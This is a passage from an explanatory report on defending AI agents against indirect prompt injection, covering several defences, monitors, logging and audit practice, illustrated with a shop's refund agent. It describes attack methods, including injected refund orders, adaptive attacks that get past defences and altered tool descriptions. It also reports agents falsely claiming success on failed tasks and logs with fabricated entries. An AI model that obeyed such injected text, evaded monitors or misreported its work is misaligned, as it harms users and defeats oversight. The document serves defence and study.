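*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a rival defence, keeps the user's request and changes the outside text so that it has less power to direct the agent. Tool calls that the user's request supports should survive this change, while those caused by an injection should disappear.

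An auxiliary language model first rewrites each tool result. It turns structured data into ordinary sentences and changes direct address into reported speech. An order to pay a refund, for example, becomes a statement that the text calls for a refund. A stricter setting also weakens claims that one step is necessary for another. The agent's model then chooses its next action again from the user's request, the real history of its actions and the rewritten results. The software compares each original call with this second set:

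- If the second set has no call to the same tool, the software blocks the original call.
- If it has an identical call, the original call goes ahead.
- If it has a call to the same tool with different arguments, a judge model decides whether the original call is consistent with the user's task.

After a block, the agent receives an empty result and a warning, then continues the task. The rewritten text serves only for comparison, because rewriting can damage details such as account numbers. When He and colleagues had the agent work directly from the rewritten text, its utility without an attack fell from 70.6% to 61.8%.

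No static attack in AgentDojo succeeded against AttriGuard with Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B. Utility without an attack rose from 57.6% to 67.4% with Gemini and fell from 59.8% to 54.4% with Llama. Each task took about three times as long, and with Llama the agent used about twice as many tokens.

He and colleagues then gave an automated attacker a description of the defence, information about which calls it had blocked, and 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. The attacker succeeded in 6.6% of cases with Gemini and 9.8% with Llama. Raising the limit to 500 attempts made no difference with Gemini. Every successful attack aimed to make the agent visit a particular website, which could pass for a sensible step in the user's task.

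These are among the better adaptive results for any defence that leaves the decision to a model. But the developers ran these tests, and independent results are worse. Zhang and colleagues found that even static attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time with GPT-4o and 7.3% with Qwen3-Max.

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, tested whether AttriGuard blocks the right calls. They built 24 pairs of cases in which outside text conflicted with the user's request. In one case of each pair, the agent proposed an action the user had authorised. In the other, it proposed a similar but unauthorised action, such as a payment to somebody else. Over repeated trials, AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of the authorised actions and 36.3% of the unauthorised ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but a security check should clearly block more unauthorised actions than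 authorised ones.

The main problem was that 58% of the unauthorised calls never reached the judge model. The software let them through automatically because an identical call had appeared in the second run. Of the calls that did reach the judge, it blocked 85% of the unauthorised ones and 66% of the authorised ones.

AttriGuard did much better when Ahad and colleagues let agents finish their tasks. In 14 tasks with conflicting text, each run five times, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 24.3% of runs without the defence and 2.9% with it. After AttriGuard blocked an unauthorised action, the agent then did what the user wanted in 12 of 13 cases. When it blocked an authorised action, the user's task failed all nine times. These live runs are more relevant to operators than the constructed pairs, but 14 tasks is a small sample.

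Ahad and colleagues also found a bug in the version they tested. After some interventions, the next tool calls ran without the usual check, which affected 18 of 168 privileged calls. Operators who install such a defence should therefore test both the block and what happens after it.

### AgentSentry: cleaning the tool result and carrying on

AgentSentry, from Zhang and colleagues, combines MELON's change with AttriGuard's. Whenever a tool returns a result, AgentSentry saves the agent's state and compares up to four versions of the next step without carrying any of them out.

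| What the model is asked to do | Tool result as it arrived | Tool result after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Version A | Version B |
| An audit: does this text try to direct the agent? | Version C | Version D |

In version C, the model quotes any passages that try to direct the agent and gives the action they would lead to. Ordinary software then deletes exactly those passages to make the cleaned result. AgentSentry raises an alarm if both the action proposed in version A disappears in version B and the action given in version C disappears in version D. Requiring both makes harmless changes in the agent's plan less likely to cause an alarm.

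Two further rules cover slower attacks. One checks for a gradual shift of influence from the user to outside text over three successive tool results. The other raises an alarm if the agent proposes a consequential action that a recent audit exposed.

After an alarm, the agent continues from the cleaned result instead of stopping. The software allows an action only if the operator's policy permits it and the user's request, the trusted state or the cleaned text supports its sensitive arguments. On one set of 560 attacks, no attack succeeded whether the agent continued or stopped at each alarm, but utility under attack was 92.3% when it continued and 55.4% when it stopped.

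Zhang and colleagues compared their system with the other three on AgentDojo. The table gives the results with GPT-4o, averaged over three kinds of static attack. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless tasks in which the defence intervened.

| Defence | Utility without attack | False-positive rate | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 0.0% | 50.4% | 26.2% |
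| Task Shield | 71.1% | 22.7% | 53.1% | 4.9% |
| MELON | 56.7% | 23.7% | 30.3% | 1.0% |
| AttriGuard | 73.2% | 25.8% | 72.3% | 4.2% |
| AgentSentry | 76.3% | 2.1% | 74.1% | 0.0% |

None of the 949 attacks against AgentSentry succeeded with any of the three models tested, and utility under attack averaged 76.1% across them. As the team points out, zero successes is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, even for attacks of the same kind.

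The comparison probably overstates AgentSentry's advantage, since AgentSentry's developers ran it. Zhu and colleagues had measured a false-positive rate of 9.3% for MELON, also with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, well below the 23.7% in the table. Still, the difference between stopping and continuing after an alarm seems real. MELON ends the entire run, so the user's task goes unfinished whenever it catches an attack.

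On harmless tasks with Qwen3-Max, AgentSentry raised the average number of model calls from 4.5 to 8.0 and the average time from 17 to 38 seconds. The delay wouldn't matter much for a queue of support tickets, but it would for a customer waiting in a chat window.

The defence was less effective on 96 longer, harder tasks that Zhang and colleagues built, in which the injection took effect only after a delay, passed through the agent's memory or was spread over several documents. Attacks succeeded in 11 of these tasks against this defence and in 71 against AttriGuard. In half of the tasks, the attacker wanted the agent to collect too much information and send it to a legitimate recipient. Seven of these 48 attacks succeeded with the rule that looks for gradual shifts, and 43 succeeded without it.

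The team tested AgentSentry with 36 adaptive attack variants aimed at parts of its design, a much smaller test than the automated searches used against MELON and AttriGuard. Only 19 variants worked on an undefended agent, and two of those also succeeded against AgentSentry. Both presented a false recipient as an ordinary fact, so the software had no instruction to remove and the cleaned text still contained the attacker's data.

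### When outside text is supposed to decide

Many legitimate tasks depend on text written by someone other than the user. "Do what this email asks" is the extreme case, because the user chooses the email but doesn't say what the agent should do. The clerk's request to deal with the next ticket is almost as extreme.

These tasks are especially difficult for MELON. If a user asks the agent to work through a to-do list on a web page, the agent will also read the list in the masked run and start on the same jobs. Its calls then match those in the original run, so MELON stops it. Zhu and colleagues tested MELON with GPT-4o, and all nine false positives were tasks of this type. They argue that these alarms identify real risks and are not errors, since anyone who can edit the page controls the agent. They are right about the risk, but the user asked for the jobs on the list, and an agent that always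 refuses them is no use for such tasks.

He and colleagues left such tasks out of their evaluation, reasoning that an attacker who can edit the to-do list can simply add another job and doesn't need an injection. Excluding these tasks, along with attacks that affect only the agent's reply, removed 4 of 96 user tasks and 62 of 944 attack cases. Checking what caused the action can't help with such tasks, because the user wanted the agent to act on the list.

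They do keep tasks in which the user delegates only part of a decision. In their example, the user asks the agent to read a web page and email Alice if it is in English, or Bob if it isn't. The page's content may determine whether the agent emails Alice or Bob, but it can't authorise an email to Carol. In the shop example, the clerk has let the ticket determine whether the agent looks up an order or considers a refund, but not whether it exports the customer list. An undeserved refund would still get through, because the clerk delegated refunds.

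Even limited delegation can make a defence less reliable. Ahad and colleagues studied a score, based on a published defence called CausalArmor, that measures how much an action depends on the user's request and how much on outside text. They changed only the source of one necessary detail in each of 24 authorised actions. For example, if a user asks for a payment to Alice, the payment is the same whether the user gives her account number or a banking tool looks it up.

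Looking up the detail made the action score as more like an attack in all 24 cases, with both of the scoring models Ahad and colleagues used. With Llama, the lookup shifted the score by 1.18 points on average, while replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one shifted it by only 0.53. No threshold separated authorised from unauthorised actions well. Thresholds that flagged no authorised actions caught only 25% of the unauthorised ones with Llama and 37.5% with Gemma. The score measures influence accurately enough, but a user may want outside text to influence an action without giving its author any authority.

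The user's authority therefore has to be recorded outside the model's behaviour. A user could delegate authority to a particular sender for particular actions, for example by telling the agent to follow a colleague's emailed requests only if they involve nothing but calendar entries. A signature or an authenticated sender address can then confirm that the email came from the colleague, and a policy check can refuse everything except calendar changes. When one agent delegates to another, the agencies want the grant to have an expiry time and a record of who passed it to whom.

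When an action remains unclear, He and colleagues suggest asking the user for a quick confirmation instead of blocking the call. This would work well in the shop, where the clerk is at work and can tell whether a ticket's request is reasonable, but much less well for an agent that runs overnight.

Verifying the sender also doesn't verify every sentence in the message. If the colleague forwards a stranger's email, her signature covers the stranger's words too. Only the limit on which actions she can request then stops the stranger from using her authority for other actions.

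## Logging and anomaly detection across the workflow

A check on one action can miss a pattern that appears only across a whole run or many tickets. One £40 refund looks ordinary, but 15 refunds to the same card in a week do not. To notice this, the shop needs to log what its agent does and compare the log with normal activity. After an attack, the same log shows which accounts and tools the attacker reached.

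### What a trace should record

David C advises operators to identify how an attacker might corrupt the system, what the attacker would want and what normal use looks like, then log enough to tell attacks from normal use. That may mean keeping the model's full input and output, along with every tool and API call. OWASP's *Input threats* adds the model version, the rate of requests, errors, and anything a detector or filter flagged. ASD's ACSC and its partners also want operators to log memory use, changes to identities and privileges, and all exchanges between agents.

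In the kettle example, a useful trace would contain the following:

| Record | Kettle example | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Full input to each model call | The shop's orders, the clerk's request, the ticket, the account record | Which text the model had processed before it requested the refund |
| Tool calls, with arguments and results | A lookup of the order, then a £40 refund and the bank's confirmation | What actually happened outside the model |
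| Source of each value | Order number from the ticket, card from the payment records | Whether an outsider supplied a sensitive detail |
| Identities | The support agent, the clerk, the customer's account | On whose authority the agent acted |
| Permission changes | A higher refund limit, and who approved it | Whether somebody widened the agent's access first |
| Versions of the model, prompts and safeguards | A new model since Monday | Whether an update explains a change in behaviour |

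The logged results have to come from the tools, because an agent's account of its work is unreliable. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), agents wrongly reported success in 45% of the airline tasks they failed and 48% of the retail ones. The share was 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. A shop that logged only the agent's closing message would miss many failed refunds, whether or not an attacker had caused them.

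### Why failed calls are an early sign

David C's early sign of an attack is a failed tool or API call, which appears while the attacker is still refining the injection. For example, the agent might request a tool it isn't allowed to use, or ask for another customer's record. The policy check refuses the request and the log records the refusal, which normal tickets rarely cause. If tickets from one account lead to several refusals, the shop can suspend that account before it pays out any money.

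Narrow permissions also help with detection, because the operator can treat refused requests as a warning. An agent with access to everything has few requests refused, so its operator loses that warning as well as the protection.

Calls also fail for ordinary reasons, such as a mistyped order number or an outage at the courier, so a monitor should compare failures with their usual rate. An attack may also cause no failures. OWASP points out that attackers can often use ready-made inputs and that limits on repeated attempts don't stop an attack that needs only one try. No call fails when a model ignores an injection either, and the only evidence is the text of the ticket.

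### Log volume and privacy

Agent logs grow quickly because each model call includes most of the text from earlier steps. Suppose an agent reads 20 tool results of 1,000 tokens each, and the software saves the full input after every result. The log then contains 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 210,000 tokens of tool results, although the originals total only 20,000. Saving each result once and recording which results each call included shrinks the log by about 90% without losing information. The six agencies recommend storage-efficient logging of this sort, partly because repetitive logs make it harder to find the entries that matter.

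Full inputs also contain customers' names, addresses and complaints, so the log becomes another target for data theft. OWASP advises operators to keep logs long enough for an investigation, within legal and contractual limits. These aims can conflict because text planted in an agent's memory may take effect weeks later, after a shop with a short retention period has deleted the ticket it came from.

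*aiAuthZ* (2026) offers a partial solution. Its software encrypts the content of each log entry and erases it when the retention period ends, but keeps the row that records the decision. An auditor can still confirm that the agent requested a refund on a certain day and that the software allowed it. But nobody can recover the customer's letter, so an investigator can no longer check it for an injection.

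### Protecting the log from the agent

An attacker who controls an agent may want to remove the evidence. A hash chain makes later changes visible. For entry number i, the software in *aiAuthZ* computes

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁, i, entryᵢ)

where SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any text into a short fingerprint. Each fingerprint depends on the one before it, so a changed or deleted entry breaks the chain from that point on. Somebody who can rewrite the whole table can also recompute every fingerprint. The operator should therefore regularly copy the latest one to outside storage that nobody can overwrite.

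The choice of outside storage depends on whom the operator needs to convince. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log inside an organisation's own systems still requires others to trust that organisation, and proposes anchoring records on a blockchain. An operator that needs to protect the log from its agent, but doesn't need to prove its own honesty to others, could use locked cloud storage.

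A hash chain cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 omissions and fabrications in a log kept by the software that ran the agent. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a separate log kept outside that software flagged all 28. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a tamper-evident recorder designed to add less than a millisecond per event, and states that completeness is not one of its goals.

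Where the log is made therefore matters more than how the software seals it. A gateway that carries every tool call can record calls whether or not the agent reports them. The agencies advise operators to run agents in isolated environments with no write access to logs, and to hold any request to delete logs until a person has approved it. They also warn that some tools act outside the monitored system, so the shop should compare its log with the payment company's list of refunds.

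### Rules, baselines, stated goals and data flow

The simplest monitors apply fixed rules, such as sending an alert after three refused calls on one customer's tickets. Rules take almost no computing power, and the clerk can see why one triggered an alert, but they cover only the patterns someone anticipated.

A baseline monitor learns from past runs which tools the agent normally calls and in what order. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email agent that forwards a message and then deletes it. Each action is permitted, but the combination is unusual and might be an attempt to hide the theft of the message. Baseline monitors can catch attacks that nobody wrote a rule for, but they also flag rare, legitimate work.

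Other monitors compare what the agent was supposed to do with what it did. The six agencies want operators to flag differences between what the agent says it intends and what it does, and to compare its current goals with an approved version. If the agent writes that it is checking a delivery date and then requests a refund, something has gone wrong. But an injection that changes the action can also change the stated intention. It is safer to compare the agent's actions with the clerk's original request, which takes the same kind of judgement as the task checks on single actions.

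Graph-based monitors record which email, file or request supplied each value in a tool call, so they can distinguish two otherwise identical sequences of tool calls in which the account number came from different sources.

Monitors that learn from examples depend heavily on suitable training data. *TrajAD* (2026), which trains a language model to check runs step by step, notes a lack of datasets that contrast normal runs with anomalous ones. A large synthetic dataset does not guarantee an accurate detector. According to *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026), an earlier detector trained on 35,000 synthetic traces had a false-positive rate of 66.7%.

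### TraceAegis: from normal traces to a verdict

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, describe a baseline monitor developed at the National University of Singapore and Ant Group. It needs only a gateway's log of tool calls, inputs and outputs, so it works without access to the agent's prompts or model. One of their test agents recommends hospital departments to patients:

1. The software collects normal traces. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress, the agent gets a list of symptom keywords, asks which departments fit, and fetches checklists from orthopaedics and psychiatry.
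2. It sorts the tools into levels. The keyword tool always comes first, so it goes at the top. The two departments can come in either order, so they share a level.
3. It splits each trace into short units. This one becomes "keywords, recommendation, orthopaedics" and "keywords, recommendation, psychiatry".
4. A language model turns the units into rules. If knee pain led to orthopaedics in one trace and arm pain did in another, the rule accepts either.
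5. When a new trace arrives, the software splits it in the same way and flags it if it contains a unit that never appeared before.
6. If the structure is familiar, a language model compares the details with the rules. A trace that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department fails here.

The splitting is essential. Without it, GPT-OSS-120B caught 58% of abnormal traces instead of 97%, because the rules mixed several kinds of visit together.

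Liu and colleagues generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces for the clinic, and the same numbers for an agent that submits procurement requests. Half of the abnormal traces had an unfamiliar sequence of calls. The rest had a familiar sequence with the wrong content, such as a referral to psychiatry for back pain. The table compares TraceAegis with the same language model judging traces on its own. The false-positive rates are calculated from the paper's precision, recall and accuracy.

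| Model and scenario | Caught, model alone | False positives, model alone | Caught, TraceAegis | False positives, TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, clinic | 78% | 2% | 97% | 8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, procurement | 49% | 2% | 93% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3, clinic | 78% | 5% | 96% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, procurement | 76% | 4% | 93% | 7% |

TraceAegis caught many more anomalies, but in three of the four cases it also raised more false alarms. With Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model, it wrongly flagged 36% of normal clinic traces and 22% of normal procurement traces. In procurement, with either model in the table, it caught all 150 unfamiliar sequences but only 130 of the 150 familiar sequences that had wrong content.

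The team also tested TraceAegis in a red-team exercise on a technology company's agent for finding software vulnerabilities. The testers planted their attacks in an authorised sandbox, and TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 altered sequences. The exercise was closer to real use than the synthetic traces, but the agent followed a fixed five-stage workflow, which suits a baseline monitor very well. The paper gives no false-positive rate for the exercise.

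### AgentArmor: checking where data and decisions come from

*AgentArmor* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats a trace like a computer program. Before each tool runs, the system, built at ByteDance, turns the trace so far into a graph and checks the graph against security rules, without needing a record of normal behaviour.

One part of the graph shows the order of events and another shows how data moved. A language model adds the links that the log doesn't contain. For example, if a user asks the agent to send a reminder to everyone at a meeting, the choice of the email tool depends on the user's request and the addresses depend on an earlier tool result. A registry supplies facts about each tool, including side effects such as creating new files.

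The software then gives each item a low, medium or high level of confidentiality and of integrity, which here means trustworthiness. If an item depends on several others, it gets the highest confidentiality and the lowest integrity among them. For every link from a source s to a destination d, the software requires

confidentiality(s) ≤ confidentiality(d) and integrity(s) ≥ integrity(d)

The first condition would stop the shop's agent from posting a customer's address on a public page. The second would stop it from sending a refund to a card number found in a ticket, if the shop had marked the refund destination as high-integrity.

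These rules are exact, but the graph they check depends on a language model's judgement. If the model misses the link between a ticket and a refund, the software finds no violation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this could let attacks through. They still call the system insensitive to adaptive attacks, but they report no tests against such attacks.

AgentArmor was tested on AgentDojo with nine types of ready-made attack. With GPT-4o, it caught 93% of the attacks that would have succeeded, with a 2% false-positive rate, and attack success fell from 28% to 4%. With GPT-4o mini, it caught 85%, with 8% false positives. Utility without an attack barely changed, from 73% to 72%.

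AgentArmor did worst on one plainly worded type of attack, catching only 40% with GPT-4o and 30% with GPT-4o mini. In those cases, the user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file, so AgentArmor treated the file as trusted by default. Operators can turn this default off, which catches more attacks but blocks more legitimate tasks.

A run took 20.9 seconds on average, including about 14.5 seconds to build the graph. Progent took 11.2 seconds and CaMeL took 46.7.

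### Agent-Sentry: a learned baseline with data sources

Agent-Sentry (unrelated to Zhang and colleagues' AgentSentry) combines a baseline with a data-flow graph. It records where each argument came from in past runs, then applies up to three checks to each new action.

A small classifier first scores the action on 17 features, such as its position in the run and the share of its arguments that came from untrusted content. It allows the action if the estimated probability of an attack is below 0.33 and blocks it at 0.66 or above. For probabilities in between, the software checks sensitive values such as account numbers and allows the action if they appeared in earlier legitimate runs or come from a verified trusted source. A language model judges the remaining cases by comparing the action with the user's request.

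The judge is meant for cases like a user's request to pay a bill in a file. The user asked for the payment, but the account number is new and comes from untrusted content. The judge therefore checks whether the number appears in the bill's normal content or in a passage of instructions. Sequeira and colleagues admit that a forged invoice that looks just like a real one could pass this check.

A test of Agent-Sentry replayed 5,380 recorded traces from seven simulated agents, 2,081 of which contained a successful injection. Agent-Sentry blocked 96.8% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 3.6% of the harmless runs. The classifier handled 96% of decisions by itself, so the average delay was 0.07 seconds per run. The judge alone, with a tuned prompt, did about as well but added 2.4 seconds. With an untuned prompt, it blocked 75.5% of attacks.

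In a harder test on the original AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks, which the system had not seen, it still blocked 90.9% of attacks but let only 64.4% of harmless runs through. Many of these tasks require the agent to take every detail from a file or an email, which was much less common in the training traces.

The paper's abstract gives better figures for these tasks, with 94.3% of attacks blocked and 95.1% of harmless runs allowed. Those figures come from a version that uses hand-defined checks instead of the classifier. The team fitted that version to every benchmark trace and then tested it on the same traces. When they held some traces back for testing, it allowed 87.1% of harmless runs, which is a more realistic guide to how it would handle new work.

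Agent-Sentry also relies on the agent's model to identify the source of each argument, which is risky because an injection may have misled that model. The software checks the identified sources against the original text, but Sequeira and colleagues say this only reduces the problem.

### How the three compare

Zhang and colleagues tested TraceAegis and AgentArmor on AgentDojo to compare them with their own system. Their results appear below, beside the developers' figures. A dash means no figure is available.

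| System | Test | Attacks or anomalies caught | False-positive rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis | Synthetic clinic and procurement traces | 93–97% | 3–8% | – |
| TraceAegis | Planted attacks on a company's agent | 94% | – | – |
| TraceAegis | AgentDojo, by Zhang and colleagues | – | 34–36% | 83.8 s per attacked run |
| AgentArmor | AgentDojo, by its developers | 85–93% | 2–8% | 20.9 s per run |
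| AgentArmor | AgentDojo, by Zhang and colleagues | – | 9–11% | 55.9 s per attacked run |
| Agent-Sentry | Its own simulated traces | 96.8% | 3.6% | 0.07 s added |
| Agent-Sentry | Unfamiliar simulated tasks | 90.9% | 35.6% | – |

The attacked runs that Zhang and colleagues timed took 26.4 seconds without a defence, so TraceAegis roughly tripled the time and AgentArmor doubled it. The increase in TraceAegis's false alarms is plausible, although Zhang and colleagues had a reason to make their rivals look bad. AgentDojo's tasks vary much more than a clinic's fixed routine, and an unfamiliar sequence there is often just a new task. For AgentArmor, part of the difference may come from how the false-alarm rate was defined. The rate its developers report changes with the type of attack, so they seem to have measured it on attacked runs in which the injection failed, whereas Zhang and colleagues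 used harmless tasks.

No published test has evaluated any of the three systems against an adaptive attacker. Sequeira and colleagues tested Agent-Sentry against three ready-made wordings, and it blocked 91% to 92% of the attacks using each one. The similar rates make sense because the monitor ignores wording, but an adaptive attacker could also imitate the tool sequences and data sources of normal work.

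Agent-Sentry's approach looks the most practical of the three for the shop, because it adds almost no delay and support tickets are fairly repetitive. But even with a false-alarm rate of 3.6%, 200 tickets a day would produce about seven false alarms, and real attacks would probably be much rarer.

### What happens after an alert

An alert should include enough information for the clerk to act. OWASP suggests including the suspected type of attack, its severity and source, the request and response concerned, and a recommended next step. It also advises operators to decide in advance how they will react, based on how likely the alert is to be correct and how much harm could follow.

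The shop's software might only log a weak signal, such as an unusual but harmless lookup. After a stronger signal, it could pause the ticket or switch the agent to a mode in which it can draft replies but not pay refunds. The six agencies recommend automatic rules that reduce an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Strong evidence of an attack would justify stopping the agent, suspending the customer's account and saving the trace before anything overwrites it.

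Pausing one ticket is usually better than pausing the whole queue. If the whole queue stops, each false alarm holds up every customer, and anyone who can write a suspicious ticket can shut down the service. Zhang and colleagues compared stopping with cleaning and continuing, and showed how much useful work a system can lose by stopping completely.

Rollback returns a system to an earlier state that the operator trusts. The shop could restore changed account records, delete notes that the agent saved to memory after reading a hostile ticket, or go back to an earlier model if an update caused the problem. To do this, it needs regular backups and a trace precise enough to show when the damage began.

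A person should then review the case. The clerk can judge whether the customer had a good reason for an odd request, and the shop's engineer can add a confirmed attack to future tests or adjust a threshold that causes too many false alarms.

### Stale baselines, valid identities and late alerts

A baseline describes past work, so it becomes less accurate whenever the work changes. If the shop starts selling gift cards, or a new model looks up the courier before the order, harmless runs will look abnormal. Agent-Sentry, for example, blocked more than a third of harmless runs on unfamiliar tasks.

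Operators can retrain the monitor on recent traces, as Sequeira and colleagues suggest, but they have to keep attacks out of the new data, or the monitor will learn to treat them as normal. TraceAegis is especially exposed to this risk because it assumes that new traces can add relationships between tools but never invalidate old ones. A hostile sequence that got into the baseline would stay there until somebody rebuilt the baseline. Operators should therefore have a person check a sample of the traces before each update, and should plan an update whenever they change the model or the tools.

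Monitors also struggle when an attacker uses the agent for something it normally does. In the agencies' procurement scenario, the logs looked legitimate because a trusted agent had approved each payment under its own identity. An undeserved refund for a kettle produces the same sequence of tool calls as a deserved one, from the same agent and to the same kind of card. Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues tested AgentArmor, no attacks from the benchmark's standard family succeeded, but 1% to 9% of attacks did when the injected text looked like ordinary instructions for using a tool.

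Comparing many runs can sometimes expose such misuse. If refunds for broken kettles triple in a week, or five refunds go to one address, the shop has a reason to investigate even though each trace looks fine. An attacker who takes only one refund will probably go unnoticed.

Even a correct alert may come too late. AgentArmor and Agent-Sentry check an action before it runs, whereas TraceAegis works from logs of completed tool calls. The agencies warn that agents can act faster than people can monitor them. By the time a clerk reads an alert, the agent may have emailed the customer list to a stranger, which a rollback cannot undo.

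The shop can delay some actions to allow time to stop them. If the payment software holds refunds until the evening, the shop can still stop them after an alert at noon, and few customers will mind the wait. Emails to new addresses and deletions without a backup need a policy check or a person's approval before they go ahead.

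## Periodic audits of models, pipelines and APIs

An audit covers the model, the pipeline around it, and the APIs that the agent's tools call (the interfaces through which programs request data or actions from each other). It takes place on a schedule and after important changes, and directly checks things that monitoring the agent's runs doesn't show, such as whether the refund cap still works, whether the credentials for last year's courier tool are still valid, and whether a new model is easier to hijack than the old one.

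### Repeating injection tests after every change

An operator should repeat its injection tests whenever it changes the model or the system instructions, since either change can invalidate earlier results. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that current evaluations can be sensitive to minor changes in meaning, so even a shop that has only reworded its refund policy needs to rerun the tests.

An operator that uses a model through a developer's API may not control when the model changes. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, recommends that developers offer previews of new models and APIs with version numbers. The operator can then stay on the old version until it has tested the new one.

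The tests should include attacks from earlier audits and incidents, new attacks aimed at the current system, and ordinary tickets to measure utility and false alarms. The attacks should arrive in tickets and tool results, because strangers reach the agent through these. In the GPT-5.6 tests reported by TechRepublic, indirect attacks succeeded far more often than direct ones.

An audit needs to run each attack more than once. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, replayed successful attacks from a public competition and found that many did not work reliably even on the original model. If an attack works half the time, a single replay misses it half the time, while five replays all miss it only about 3% of the time.

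The auditor should also report a separate result for each harmful goal. In CAISI's 2025 tests, the average over all five goals hid the high success rate and severe consequences of getting the agent to download and run a malicious program.

Auditors have to read the traces as well as the scores. When CAISI reviewed transcripts from a cybersecurity benchmark, it found three cases of GPT-5 and one of o3 solving a task by finding the answer or a walkthrough online. Injection tests can understate an agent's vulnerability, because an agent that crashes before it opens the ticket containing the injected instructions will appear to have resisted the attack.

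### Agents, tools, memory and permissions

A pipeline audit starts with an inventory of every agent, tool, model and third-party component, and how they connect. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise operators to periodically compare their registry of agents with the agents actually running. To do this, the shop could list every credential that appears in a month of gateway logs. If a credential belongs to no registered agent, somebody has connected something without approval. The shop can probably shut down any registered agent that made no calls that month.

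Third-party components need closer attention because their suppliers can change them. The agencies also warn that attackers may publish malicious tools under names resembling those of legitimate tools, and that some tools load new software packages while running. The inventory should therefore record each component's supplier and exact version.

Tool descriptions are easy to overlook. The model reads them along with the rest of its input to learn what each tool does and when to use it. In April 2025, researchers at Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack in which a server offered a harmless tool and later changed its description. The new description made the agent misuse a different tool, which the user had already approved. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) points out that approval prompts didn't help, because the user never had to approve the malicious tool. The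 demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but it doesn't measure how many tool servers are malicious or flawed.

The shop can store a fingerprint of each tool's description when it approves the tool, then have software check the current description against it at every start-up. This takes almost no effort, whereas a quarterly audit could leave a changed description in use for three months. The fingerprint does not cover the tool's behaviour, because a supplier can change the software behind a remote service without changing the description. The auditor therefore also has to call the tool with test data and compare the results with earlier ones.

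The audit needs to cover the agent's memory because a planted note can remain there after the ticket it came from is closed. The auditor can list every saved note with its source and date, remove those with no known source, and have a person read any that contain instructions. The list also needs to include configuration files that the agent loads in every session, since SmarterArticles reports that attackers have started planting malicious ones.

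Permissions tend to accumulate, because people grant access when a task fails and rarely withdraw it. An auditor can compare the permissions an agent holds with those it uses. If a shop's agent holds 14 permissions and has used six in the last 90 days, somebody should justify or remove the other eight. Software shouldn't remove them automatically, because a permission that the shop needs only for product recalls will also look unused.

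### Testing each API without the agent

The refund tool sends its requests to an endpoint, an address in the payment system's API. If the endpoint pays whatever the agent requests, no further check protects the money. The auditor should therefore bypass the agent and send requests to each endpoint from test accounts.

RAND, a US research organisation, links its recommended controls for AI systems to the API risks that OWASP listed in 2023. The shop can run simple tests for four of those risks. The payment software should refuse every request in the table.

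| Test request | OWASP's name for the flaw if the request succeeds |
|---|---|
| Any request with an expired credential | Broken authentication |
| A refund, with a credential that may only read tickets | Broken function level authorization |
| A refund on one test customer's order, for another test customer's ticket | Broken object level authorization |
| Any request to an old endpoint that the shop thought it had retired | Improper inventory management |

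The object-level flaw is probably the most dangerous of these for an agent. The credential is valid and its owner is allowed to pay refunds, so the only thing wrong with the request is which order it refers to. A test that goes through the agent can miss the flaw, because a well-behaved model never sends the kind of request that a hijacked one might.

The auditor should also withdraw a permission partway through a test run and check that the next call fails. If it succeeds, the software is relying on a stored decision, as in the support-ticket scenario from ASD's ACSC.

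### Evidence, triggers and schedules

The next table lists what an auditor of the shop would collect and which events should prompt a check ahead of schedule.

| Level | Evidence to collect | Events that should trigger a check |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Model version, system instructions, settings, attacks used, attempts per attack, full traces | A new model or version, edited system instructions, a changed detector or threshold |
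| Pipeline | Registry, gateway logs, approved and current tool descriptions, memory notes with sources, each permission and who approved it | A new tool or supplier, a changed description, a new type of task, wider permissions |
| API | Test requests, responses and the server's own logs | A new endpoint, a changed permission rule, a new way of logging in |

A confirmed attack should trigger checks at all three levels. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends collecting and analysing evidence, then verifying and strengthening containment before the agent resumes work. News of attacks elsewhere can also justify an early audit. SmarterArticles reports that the security company Check Point's detections of indirect injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed, though some of these were presumably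 false alarms.

Auditors who use a language model to read the evidence or write it up face the same problem as the shop, because traces from a hostile ticket contain the hostile text. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested planted text against five models that were drafting compliance documents. On average, 10.7% of attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8% against GPT-4o and 89.7% against Qwen2.5-7B. The source documents were synthetic, but these rates are high enough that a person should check the original records behind any important finding.

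Few sources state how often to audit. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend "regular" assessments without giving an interval. RAND specifies quarterly audits, but only for vulnerabilities that come with third-party models. The shop could sensibly run the automatic comparisons daily and the injection tests at every change, and bring in an outside tester perhaps once a year.

### Which of these are requirements

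None of the documents discussed here is itself a law. The six agencies offer advice, and so does OWASP.

ETSI comes closest to setting requirements. Its standard uses "shall" for what an organisation must do to comply and "should" for recommendations.

| Audit-related task | ETSI's wording |
|---|---|
| Keep an inventory of assets and their connections | Shall |
| Test the system before deployment | Shall |
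| Re-run evaluations on released models before using them | Shall |
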